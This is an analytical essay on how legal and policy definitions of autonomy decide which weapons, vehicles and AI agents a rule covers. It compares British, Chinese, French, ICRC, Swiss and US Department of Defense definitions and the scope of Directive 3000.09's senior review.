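# How the definition of autonomy decides which AI systems a rule controls

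## What a definition of autonomy does in a rule

In the plainest sense, a machine is autonomous if it can perform a task without human input once switched on. Armed forces, standards bodies and legislators have been writing rules for such machines, including weapons, cars and earth-moving machinery, for more than a decade. Drafters are now turning to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools or machines. Each rule must specify which machines it covers, but there is no agreed definition of autonomy. When states held their first multilateral talks on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, the defense analyst Paul Scharre found the discussion serious but the participants confused about what they were discussing.

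### Scope clauses and duties

A rule's scope clause determines which systems the rule applies to. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what a rule regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when it applies. A definition of autonomy helps determine what the rule regulates. Schuett also distinguishes the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of its terms ("AI means..."), which usually appears elsewhere in the text. A drafter can change which systems a rule covers by editing either one.

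The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive to the American military, separates these parts into a section on applicability, a policy section that contains the duties, and a glossary. One duty is to get approval from three senior officials for certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A mine could reasonably be called autonomous, since it waits, senses something and explodes without human help, but the directive does not apply to mines, so they do not need this approval.

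A rule's duties, however strict, don't apply to a system outside its scope clause. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous weapon system" for one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No such weapon existed, so a total ban that used the British definition would not have removed any weapons from the arsenals of 2017. DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, a Danish research institute's commentary on that year's United Nations talks, objects that a definition of this kind pushes the debate far into the future and overlooks weapons already in use. The definition took up most of the five days of talks, which is unsurprising because the wording would decide which weapons states could keep.

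States adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019. In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*, the legal scholar Nurbanu Hayir considers such steps mostly futile as long as governments can escape them by disputing what an autonomous weapon is. That seems right for commitments between states that distrust one another, but it's too strong for rules in general, because a single institution can write and apply its own definition. The Department has applied the American directive since 2012 without any international agreement on terms.

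A definition can also exist with no duties attached. *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), from the international standards organization ISO, sets out levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machines but imposes no requirements on them. Its definitions have no legal force, but they can gain some if a legislator later uses them in a law.

### Covering too much and covering too little

Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone over in a public park, and the town council bans "autonomous machines" from the footpaths. The council defines them as powered machines that move without a person steering them. The ban also covers the park's robot lawnmower, which crosses the path at walking pace and has never caused a problem. The delivery company then hires a remote worker to watch twenty robots and use a joystick to move any that get stuck. The company can now argue that a person steers its robots,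 so it puts them back on the footpaths.

The council's definition is over-inclusive because it covers the lawnmower, and under-inclusive because it leaves out the delivery robots. It is also not easy to fix. A ban on every powered machine with no person aboard would cover the delivery robots, but it would also cover a child's radio-controlled car.

Schuett judges a definition against the rule's objective. Given that objective, a definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. People must therefore settle what the rule is for before they can call a definition too broad, and much of the argument over the word "autonomous" is about that purpose. In European Union law, Schuett ties over-inclusiveness to the principle of proportionality, under which a measure may not go further than its aims require,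 while under-inclusiveness is a failure of effectiveness.

Schuett adds four more tests. A definition should be precise, understandable to people without expert knowledge, practicable (an official can apply it with little effort and ordinary information) and flexible enough to survive technical change. The tests can conflict. The council could ban "machines that endanger people on foot", which fits its purpose almost perfectly, but a park warden couldn't tell by looking which machines those are. Vagueness can also invalidate a law. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law fails due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Schuett drew the list from EU and US law alone and doesn't claim it is complete. Neither body of law binds treaty negotiators, but they want a clear and workable definition for much the same reasons.

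Drafters can easily make a definition under-inclusive by accident if they define a machine by its success. Some definitions of AI refer to systems that achieve their goals. Schuett points out that a driverless car unable to recognize pedestrians reliably would then fall outside the definition, although it is the car a regulator should worry about most. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation has a similar problem. It defines autonomous mobile machinery by a mode in which all the machine's essential safety functions are ensured without an operator's permanent interaction. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a German digital research institute, notes that a machine would stop being "autonomous" as soon as one of those functions was no longer guaranteed, whereas most people would say it had become unsafe.

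### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Three similar words cause much of the trouble. In one common usage, which Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe, they mark a rising scale of complexity:

- *Automatic* machines give a simple mechanical response to something in their surroundings. Toasters, mechanical thermostats, trip wires and mines are examples.
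- *Automated* machines follow more complex rules. Scharre and Horowitz put programmable thermostats here, and self-driving cars too.
- *Autonomous* machines direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can predict their behavior directly by inspecting the code. A robot that taught itself to walk would count.

There are no clear boundaries between the grades. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that some experts see an autonomous system as just a more intelligent automated one, while others see a difference in kind. The second group holds that an automated system is predictable to anyone who knows its rules, while an autonomous one works from an understanding of what its users want, so its overall activity is predictable but its individual actions may not be. Hayir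 found that some authors class the same anti-vehicle mine as "automatic" and others as "automated". For road vehicles, *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) lists "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "robotic" and "driverless" among the words that people use interchangeably.

Engineers and lawyers want different things from the vocabulary. Engineers want terms that describe how a machine will behave, because a machine that follows fixed rules needs different testing from one that has learned its own. Many engineers avoid "autonomous" because it suggests self-government to them. One of them, Nicols, told Mobility Engineering Technology that the main standard on driving automation treats the term as deprecated because it could imply "almost like a self-governance" in a car. In its glossary, bidt prefers to apply "automated" to an activity, such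 as driving, rather than to the vehicle.

A lawyer cares more about the label's consequences, such as who must get approval and who is responsible for the harm. The system's inner workings may hardly matter for those questions. Hayir argues that if a machine selects the target, it makes no difference under the laws of war whether the weapon is automated or autonomous. The bidt entry likewise says that how such a machine was programmed probably matters little to the families of the people it kills.

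Official definitions of "autonomous" can differ widely. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terminology, applies the word only to a system that can modify its own "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A driverless tractor that plows whatever field its owner chooses could well count as autonomous under the Machinery Regulation, but it would not under the ISO/IEC definition because it cannot change its own intended use or goal.

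Governments have made use of how loosely autonomy is defined. At the United Nations talks in 2018, Italy, Sweden and France each said that existing automated weapons were outside the discussion, and Italy described these weapons as rule-governed and "entirely predictable". Hayir thinks such statements are usually a way to keep existing weapons out of the definition. In a joint paper the same year, Estonia and Finland argued that the distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is not clear-cut, partly because automated systems can be unpredictable too.

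Scharre and Horowitz make a respectable case for leaving existing weapons out. They argue that public worry about autonomous weapons concerns future machines, so a definition that covers large numbers of existing ones is "almost certainly wrong". This won't persuade anyone who, like DIIS, thinks the problem has already begun. But even if they are right about where the line should fall, the automated/autonomous distinction is still a poor way to draw it, because officials who can't agree on how to label a mine won't agree on harder cases.

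### Three things that "autonomy" can measure

Scharre and Horowitz distinguish three things people mean when they call a machine more or less autonomous: how far a human is involved, how complex the machine is, and which task the human has handed over. These vary independently. A toaster and a mine are about equally simple, and both finish the job alone once someone has set them, but only mines are the subject of treaties, because their task is different. Similarly, a thermostat can become more complex and still control only the heating.

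Three standard phrases describe human involvement in terms of a control loop. A human is *in the loop* if the machine performs part of a function and then waits for a person before continuing. A human is *on the loop* if the machine can perform the whole function alone while a person watches and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene once the machine is running. Many writers call the corresponding machines semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous.

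The wording of a scope clause can decide which weapons a rule covers. France told the 2016 talks that an autonomous weapon is one with no human supervision at all after activation. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Only the American definition covers a large class of guns and missiles that have human-supervised autonomous modes and defend bases and vehicles against sudden attack. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such weapons in 2015.

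Whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop has weaknesses as a legal test. Some defensive weapons exist because an incoming missile may leave a human no time to respond, so the person "on the loop" can shut the system down but can hardly judge each shot. Some systems also change modes during a mission, which Boulanin and Verbruggen call sliding autonomy. Hayir observes that a drone that takes off by itself but needs a person to choose its targets falls into one category for flying and another for shooting.

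Because of that last difficulty, many specialists prefer to start with the task. Scharre and Horowitz say it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without specifying the function. Even a car that drives itself leaves the choice of destination to a passenger. Boulanin and Verbruggen take the same approach, partly because they can still ask about human involvement and complexity for each function.

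### The steps of an attack

For weapons, the functions are the steps between looking for a target and hitting it. On a warship under missile attack, the radar *acquires* an object (detects it) and *tracks* its path. A person or machine *identifies* the object as a missile and not an airliner, *cues* it (brings it to an operator's attention) and *prioritizes* it against other threats. The next step is *selection*, the decision to attack this particular object. The gun or launcher then *aims* and fires at the right moment, and the interceptor *homes in* and *detonates*. The order varies from weapon to weapon, and machines already perform many of these steps in weapons that no one calls autonomous.

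Most definitions compress this sequence into two verbs, "select" and "engage" (or "attack"), but they don't all assign the same steps to each verb. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines "select" broadly to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The Department of Defense's glossary limits target selection to identifying an individual target or specific group *for engagement*. The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling Text* (December 2025) uses three verbs, "identify, select, and engage". On a literal reading, the third verb adds a condition, so it can only shrink the class of weapons covered.

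### The texts and the choices

That draft came from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons, which works by consensus under a treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026, 128 states agreed on a final text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text contains a working description, or "characterization", of the weapons, which is based on what a system can do, as the chair explained in the United Nations transcript of the session. There is still no treaty in which to use this characterization. In November, the convention's review conference did not open negotiations and undertook only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

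The American directive, by contrast, is an internal policy that binds one country's military. An engineering standard for road vehicles sorts driving systems into levels, and some legislatures have based traffic and liability law on such levels. Civilian law on AI mostly defines "AI systems" or "automated decisions" rather than autonomous machines. For AI agents, there are so far mainly competing definitions and scales.

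Whoever drafts a scope clause for any of these has to make much the same choices:

1. Whether to define the whole machine or particular functions of it.
2. Which functions count, and where one ends and the next begins.
3. How much human involvement takes a system out of scope, and whether the person must act or need only be able to.
4. Whether a system falls under the rule because of what it can do or because of what its makers and users intend.
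5. Whether to draw one line or grade systems into several levels, and which duties to attach at each.
6. For AI agents, which of the answers worked out for weapons and cars still hold when the machine is software and its user can hand it a new task every hour.

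## Choosing what to define: the whole machine or its functions

A definition of autonomous weapons can describe a kind of machine, usually a very advanced one, and cover only weapons that match the description. It can instead name functions, such as selecting and attacking a target, and cover every weapon that performs them without a person, however crude the weapon is.

The two methods can lead to opposite answers about the same hardware. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told a parliamentary committee in March 2023 that this had happened with Britain and the United States. One government had said that it used autonomous weapons only under human supervision, and the other that it had none and would never use them, "when they are talking about the same systems" (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

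### Britain's machine that understands orders

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence doctrine note on drones, defines an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings, chooses among several courses of action and brings about a desired state without depending on human oversight and control, "although these may still be present". Whether a machine counts as autonomous therefore depends on its capabilities, regardless of whether anyone supervises it.

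The ministry contrasted this with an "automated" system, which predictably follows predefined rules. It added that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must match a human's understanding of a situation. Nobody could build such a system in 2011, and the ministry itself concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous. It expected manufacturers to call very complex machines autonomous, but wrote that these would still be automated as long as they logically followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

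The note's legal chapter suggests how much this leaves out. The ministry imagined a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. It said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the control system properly assessed the requirements of the law of war. Such a drone would find and kill people without a human making a decision about any of them. Yet the passage comes under the heading "Increasing Automation", and by the ministry's own test the drone could well count as automated. The ministry also thought the software would be very hard to test and certify, and it did not intend to take humans out of the chain of command over weapons.

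The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept the definition almost word for word and added that the ministry's terms "are tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to its reading of international law. The policy was that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any. This promise was easy to keep because such weapons "currently do not exist". Phalanx, a gun in service since the 1980s, can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The ministry classed it as automated and pointed out that a person always sets the limits of such automatic modes.

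Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, objected in *Shifting definitions* that a pledge like this could look progressive without constraining any weapon Britain might want to build. That is logically correct, but the ministry also promised separately to keep all its weapons under human control. That promise was the real constraint, and it didn't depend on the definition.

The two British definitions also leave a gap between them. A target-recognition program trained on a million photographs is a poor fit for "automated" because nobody can predict its output by reading its rules, and it isn't "autonomous" either because it has no grasp of a commander's purpose. This gap was a small flaw in 2011, but it is serious now that the weapons in dispute often use machine learning.

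Machines may eventually meet the threshold. In 2011 the ministry reported a rough consensus that artificial intelligence was more than five and less than fifteen years away, a period that ended in 2026. AI agents now take a goal in plain words and choose the steps toward it, which sounds much like acting on "higher level intent and direction". They may lack a human's grasp of a battlefield, but the ministry includes that requirement only in its commentary, not in the definition. The definition, which no machine could meet in 2011, might one day cover a cheap drone with a language model on board but still exclude a deadlier drone that follows fixed rules.

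### Weapons that nobody has built

China took a different route to a similar result. In April 2018 it proposed that lethal autonomous weapons have five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces:

- *Lethality*: the weapon carries a large enough payload to kill.
- *Autonomy*: no human intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- *Impossibility of termination*: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
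- *Indiscriminate effects*: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- *Evolution*: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions.

One can imagine a weapon with any one of these features, but it is hard to find one with all five. A manufacturer could take any machine out of the definition by fitting an off switch. A drone that learns but attacks only tanks also falls outside it, because the drone discriminates between targets. An old-fashioned landmine comes close to meeting the definition, since it is lethal, needs no operator, is hard to call off and can be set off by anyone who steps on it, but it never learns. The law of war already forbids weapons with the fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, because it prohibits attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

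Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called this characterization very narrow and noted its timing. In December 2016 China had supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modeled on the one against blinding lasers. The 2018 paper did not repeat that support, but a few days after its release the Chinese delegation called for a ban. If that ban had applied only to weapons with all five features, it would have covered almost no existing weapons.

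In a working paper for the Geneva talks, China (2022) proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It used the same five features, slightly reworded, to identify the unacceptable kind. Under the 2018 text, a drone that selects its own targets but has an off switch was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so no rule on such weapons would have covered it. The 2022 text can class that drone as an acceptable autonomous weapon, subject to regulation. China also left the list open with the words "not limited to" and said that the sorting would not hamper further discussion of a definition. In a later paper to the treaty's members, China (2025) cited its earlier position papers as part of its contribution to the talks.

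France's threshold required a total absence of human supervision, which it defined as "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command". The weapon also had to be able to move, adapt to its surroundings, choose a target and fire, all without human validation. A weapon with a working radio link to command falls outside this definition, even if no one ever uses the link. It's hard to imagine a general wanting a weapon that can't receive orders, and the British ministry made much the same point in 2017 about the machines it had imagined.

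France later divided autonomous weapons into two classes. It wants to outlaw *fully* autonomous weapons, which operate outside human control and the chain of command, and to regulate *partially* autonomous ones. Its old threshold now defines the fully autonomous class, which still has no known members. A reader could easily mistake France's opposition to fully autonomous weapons for a position on weapons in use. The Dutch peace organization PAX warned about this kind of mistake in *Keeping Control* (2021) and advised anyone studying a European state's position to check its definition first.

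### Naming the functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, starts with a weapon's functions. It took up the idea of "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets, at an expert meeting in March 2014. It then put the phrase in the title of a second meeting, which representatives of 20 states attended at Versoix, near Geneva, in March 2016. The program, printed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), included a talk on "Russia's automated and autonomous weapons", two categories that the British definition separates. In a paper for the Geneva talks the next month, the ICRC (2016) described its views as still evolving, partly because it was learning more about what weapons could already do.

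The International Committee of the Red Cross had settled its position by 2021. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told the House of Lords committee in 2023 that it defines an autonomous weapon as "a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, learning or understanding. Hinds said that a definition tied to particular technology would quickly become redundant.

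Hinds distinguished these critical functions from navigation and take-off by what the user knows. The user activates the weapon and gives it a target profile, such as the shape or heat of a certain vehicle, and the weapon strikes when its sensors find a match. The user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike. Most of the ICRC's legal and ethical worries come from this ignorance, which is the same whether the weapon contains a neural network or a pressure plate. A drone that flies itself to an area and waits for a pilot to pick the target doesn't create this problem.

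The definition therefore covers a lot of old equipment, which Hinds did not consider a defect. She named air defense systems on warships and active protection systems on tanks, which shoot at incoming projectiles, and accepted that a mine is "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system".

Switzerland goes further and defines autonomous weapons as those that can carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law (the law of war) "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". The functions covered are the tasks that this law governs, so the definition doesn't list them separately. Commanders have legal duties to verify that a target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions, so a weapon that took over any of these tasks could count, even if a person still gave the order to fire.

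The wording will not go out of date when the technology changes, but it sets no obvious lower limit on which systems count. A missile that merely keeps its lock on a target the pilot chose arguably does part of what the law once required of a human. An official would also need legal training to apply the wording. The Swiss seem to have known about these problems. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that, at the 2017 talks, Switzerland said regulating weapons might require a narrower definition, but discussing them did not. It wanted to keep existing and near-term technology in the discussion, partly because this would help show how such systems can comply with the law.

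Other states were divided that week. Finland urged agreement on the critical functions, according to the next issue of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Sweden warned against a technical definition because the same technology has civilian uses, and Israel thought autonomous weapons were too difficult to define at that stage. The functional approach has since gained support, and the GGE's draft text follows it with the phrase "identify, select, and engage."

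A functional definition can also be too narrow. Daragh Murray, who teaches law at Queen Mary University of London, gave the Lords an example in which software sifts intelligence and identifies a target, the target passes through the military's usual process, and an ordinary fighter jet attacks it. A machine may have made the decisive judgment, but no weapon selected and attacked anything by itself. Lubell had the same worry and would prefer rules about human involvement that cover all weapons and every stage of targeting. Hinds replied that software that advises a human raises different legal questions from a weapon that replaces one. That distinction is fair so long as the human really decides. If the pilot approves whatever the software suggests, Murray's case closely resembles the one that worries the ICRC.

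### The House of Lords against the ministry

The most thorough public criticism of the British definition came from a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament. In April 2018 its report *AI in the UK* compared the definition with those from Austria, France, the Holy See, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United States. The committee concluded that all eight set a lower bar, because they looked at human involvement and did not require a machine to understand anything. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had told the committee that the British bar was so high as to be effectively meaningless.

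The committee was right that Britain's definition was unusual in what it measured, but it was a little generous to some of the other governments, whose definitions also had no systems to apply to. Italy's covered only systems "entirely beyond human control" that adapt independently of their programming, and France's required a weapon to be cut off from its own army.

The Lords thought the definition limited Britain's part in the Geneva debate, and said it "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". They wanted the ministry to bring it into line with the rest of the world within eight months. The ministry replied on May 1, in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018), that it had "no plans to change the definition" and that the GGE had not yet agreed on one. The ministry had a point, because other countries did not share a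 definition that Britain could copy. But its answer was odd, because the committee had complained that Britain's definition was getting in the way of agreement.

According to the government's web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, the ministry eventually withdrew the 2017 doctrine. It was left without an operational definition. In December 2023, a second Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, called this a handicap and proposed two definitions. "Fully" autonomous weapons would need no operator, once activated, to find and choose their targets or to use lethal force on them. "Partially" autonomous weapons would make some of their own decisions in critical functions, including identification and classification.

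Despite the word "fully", this is a functional definition with a fairly low threshold. In 2017 the ministry had used the term fully autonomous weapon for a machine that didn't exist, whereas the committee's phrase would cover weapons already in service. People would dispute the borderline cases. A ship's gun that only shoots down missiles may not use "lethal force", for instance, and "partially" autonomous could cover almost any modern weapon that helps to classify what its sensors detect.

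The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024) accepted that definitions help in making policy, but said the government did not intend to adopt an official one "at this time". The main reason was political. Campaigners and some states treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning the systems it describes, and the ministry thought such a treaty would constrain Britain while less scrupulous adversaries ignored it. The ministry also objected on technical grounds that the proposed wording depended on what a system could do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls prevented it from ever acting autonomously in practice.

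The campaign group Drone Wars, in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), took the ministry to be claiming that a definition would make Britain more vulnerable to Russian military action, and asked scornfully, "Really?" This is somewhat unfair, since the ministry was worried about a treaty, not about defining the term. Members of the Lords were divided when they debated the policy, Computer Weekly reported, with some asking for more caution and others for less restraint.

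A better criticism is that the ministry still needed the concept. In the same document, it declared that Britain opposes the creation and use of autonomous weapons without meaningful human control across their life cycle, though it had just declined to define such weapons. By the committee's account, it had also accepted that humans must have appropriate control over any autonomous weapon that can "identify, select and attack targets". That is very nearly the ICRC's definition, and Hinds told the Lords that the two were closely aligned. In its commitments, Britain seems to have moved from a high threshold to a functional test while refusing to call that test a definition.

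### What a broad definition costs

The best argument for a high threshold is that a lower one could cover weapons that protect people. When rockets are fired at a base, nobody has time to assess each one and press a button. In 2011 the British ministry defended the land-based relative of Phalanx, then in use in Afghanistan, on these grounds. It judged that not using the automatic mode would do enough damage to justify any harm the mode was likely to cause. A ban that included this system would get soldiers killed and might not save anyone. The ministry also wanted more automation to assist pilots and help aircraft survive in defended airspace, and a broad definition could discourage that research.

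There is also a principled argument for leaving predictable systems out of the definition. Major Kitty McKendrick, then a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, told the House of Lords in its first inquiry that a system told to look for certain features is not "genuinely autonomous", because it acts "in accordance with a predictable program". If the public is afraid of machines that do things nobody foresaw, a rule about those machines should not cover a gun from the 1980s that follows a predictable program.

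Supporters of a functional test can answer most of this by pointing out that defining a weapon as autonomous doesn't ban it. The ICRC's definition covers a warship's air defenses, but the ICRC wants to limit where they operate, for how long and against what, not prohibit them. Hinds said that militaries already apply such limits. These weapons mostly fire at projectiles and military equipment, whose legal status doesn't change the way a hospital's does if troops briefly use it as a base. A functional test is also much easier to apply. An inspector can find out whether a weapon waits for a person before each attack, but it's not clear what the inspector would look for to decide whether the weapon understands intent.

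The case against a broad definition depends largely on the duties attached to it. If the only duty is a prohibition, states that own automatic defenses have good reason to insist on a high threshold. The British government feared in 2024 that any definition would end up in such a rule, and the fear had some basis, since 22 countries supported a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons by late 2017. If the rule instead regulates most autonomous weapons and prohibits a few, a functional definition can set the rule's scope and a stricter test can identify the weapons it bans.

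Several governments have moved toward this arrangement, including some that began with high thresholds. Switzerland (2024) told the United Nations that a combination of specific prohibitions and regulations should be at the center of any instrument. China's split between unacceptable and acceptable weapons has the same form, as does France's split between full and partial autonomy.

They still disagree widely on what to prohibit. Switzerland would ban weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably predict, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons*. The ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons and every autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force to people. It would therefore prohibit a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence, has an off switch and never learns. Under China's five features, that gun is not an unacceptable weapon, so a state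 could keep it.

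## Separating selecting a target from engaging it

A definition based on functions needs clear verbs, and "select" is much less clear than "engage". Engaging a target means using force against it, and an observer can normally tell when that happens. But a person and a machine can share the work of selecting. For example, a person may choose a type of target and an area of sea, and leave the machine to choose the ship.

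The US military has had to apply this distinction since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense replaced it with a new version in January 2023.

### The definitions in the directive

Under the 2023 text, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning stayed the same. Some autonomous weapons are also *operator-supervised*, which means they are designed to let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

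A *semi-autonomous* weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense lets the weapon perform the other steps of an attack itself, including ranking the selected targets and homing in on them, as long as the operator keeps control over selecting them. The glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

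The results can be counterintuitive. A missile that flies for an hour without contact, finds its own way to a ship and sinks it is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles is autonomous, even if a sailor stands beside it ready to switch it off, because nobody chose those particular missiles.

Suppose a navy gives the same missile a different order on each of three days. On Monday the order is to sink one destroyer that a patrol aircraft has photographed. On Tuesday it is to sink any ship in the flotilla that left port that morning. On Wednesday it is to search a strait and sink any destroyer of a certain class. The missile is semi-autonomous on Monday and Tuesday and autonomous on Wednesday, although its hardware has not changed. Tuesday's and Wednesday's orders are classified differently because the glossary defines a "specific target group"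 as a discrete group, such as a particular flotilla or formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or a particular model.

It makes sense to draw the line there because on Tuesday somebody knew about particular ships in a particular place and could have checked whether a hospital ship was sailing with them, whereas on Wednesday the operator knew only what the class looks like.

Homing missiles complicate this distinction. Many switch on their seekers only after launch and lock on to whatever they then detect, so the missile may hold no record of which ship the crew meant. The department still classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if its crews follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view. That is sensible, since the crew chooses the target by choosing when and where to fire. But an inspector can't classify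 the missile by taking it apart, because the answer depends partly on how the crew uses it.

### Capability and intention

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. A missile seems to meet both definitions if it has the software for Wednesday's order but its navy plans to give only Monday's and Tuesday's.

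The department decides most such cases by how the weapon is intended to operate. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the directive's special review if none of its modes is intended to be autonomous. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for this purpose.

A test based only on capability would cover too many weapons. Many homing missiles could pick their own targets if someone fired them into a large enough area, so senior officials would have to review weapons that crews have aimed at chosen targets for decades. An intention test is weak because intentions can change quickly, with no new hardware and perhaps no new software.

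The department has two safeguards against this. Its acquisition guidance must require officials to document any finding that a weapon is exempt, and they should do so before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific approval. Both safeguards are constraints, but outsiders cannot check whether officials and commanders follow them.

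### Which weapons need approval

Three officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intend, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

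Four kinds of weapon need no such review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at materiel to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels
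- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

Every other autonomous weapon needs the review, including any that would choose people as targets. In an urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

The review is a procedure for getting permission, and the directive bans no type of weapon. People inside the department have misread this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the 2023 revision, describes an army colonel working on counter-drone technology who believed the policy forbade uses of autonomy that it expressly exempts. The colonel's mistake made the directive stricter in practice than its text requires.

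A defense official made a different mistake in June 2026, telling reporters that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not contain that phrase, and by definition an autonomous weapon needs no further action from its operator once it is on. The department instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can do this when they decide where to send a weapon and what it may attack, without approving each shot. This requirement and the rules on testing also cover semi-autonomous weapons, so labeling a weapon semi-autonomous exempts it only from the senior review.

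Little evidence exists about how officials apply the definition, so working out which weapons it covers means reasoning from the text. For DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), reporters spent months asking whether any autonomous weapon had been approved, and officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. The department was still largely silent when the same outlet published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

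### What the department changed in 2023

The 2023 text was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original. Breaking Defense counted 24 pages where there had been 15, with a new flow chart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to help with reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The core definitions hardly moved. Several smaller changes affected what the review covers:

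| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Determining that a target or specific group "is to be engaged" | Identifying a target or specific group for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, which excludes a class or model |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Could not select humans as targets; defended crewed bases, or the crewed platforms that carried them | May fire only at materiel; may also protect a base or platform from elsewhere, over a network |
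| Defense of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised and used only against materiel |
| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets | No equivalent rule |
| Modified weapons | No detailed rule | New review if the algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differ substantially |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such limit, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |
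| Non-weapons outside the scope | Unarmed, uncrewed platforms | All unarmed platforms and all systems that are not weapons |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is probably the most important of these. In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted defensive weapons that protected people from attacks too fast or too numerous for a human to handle. A drone boat has nobody aboard to protect, but a weapon defending it could kill the crew of an attacking speedboat without having gone through the senior review, because the speedboat presumably counts as materiel. The department would probably answer that an operator must still supervise the weapon and that an uncrewed fleet is of little use if anyone can sink it.

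The loss of the communications rule matters less than it seems, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when its radio link fails has an autonomous mode and would need the review anyway. But the rule was a direct design requirement for engineers, and without it, whether such a weapon is reviewed depends on an official classifying it correctly.

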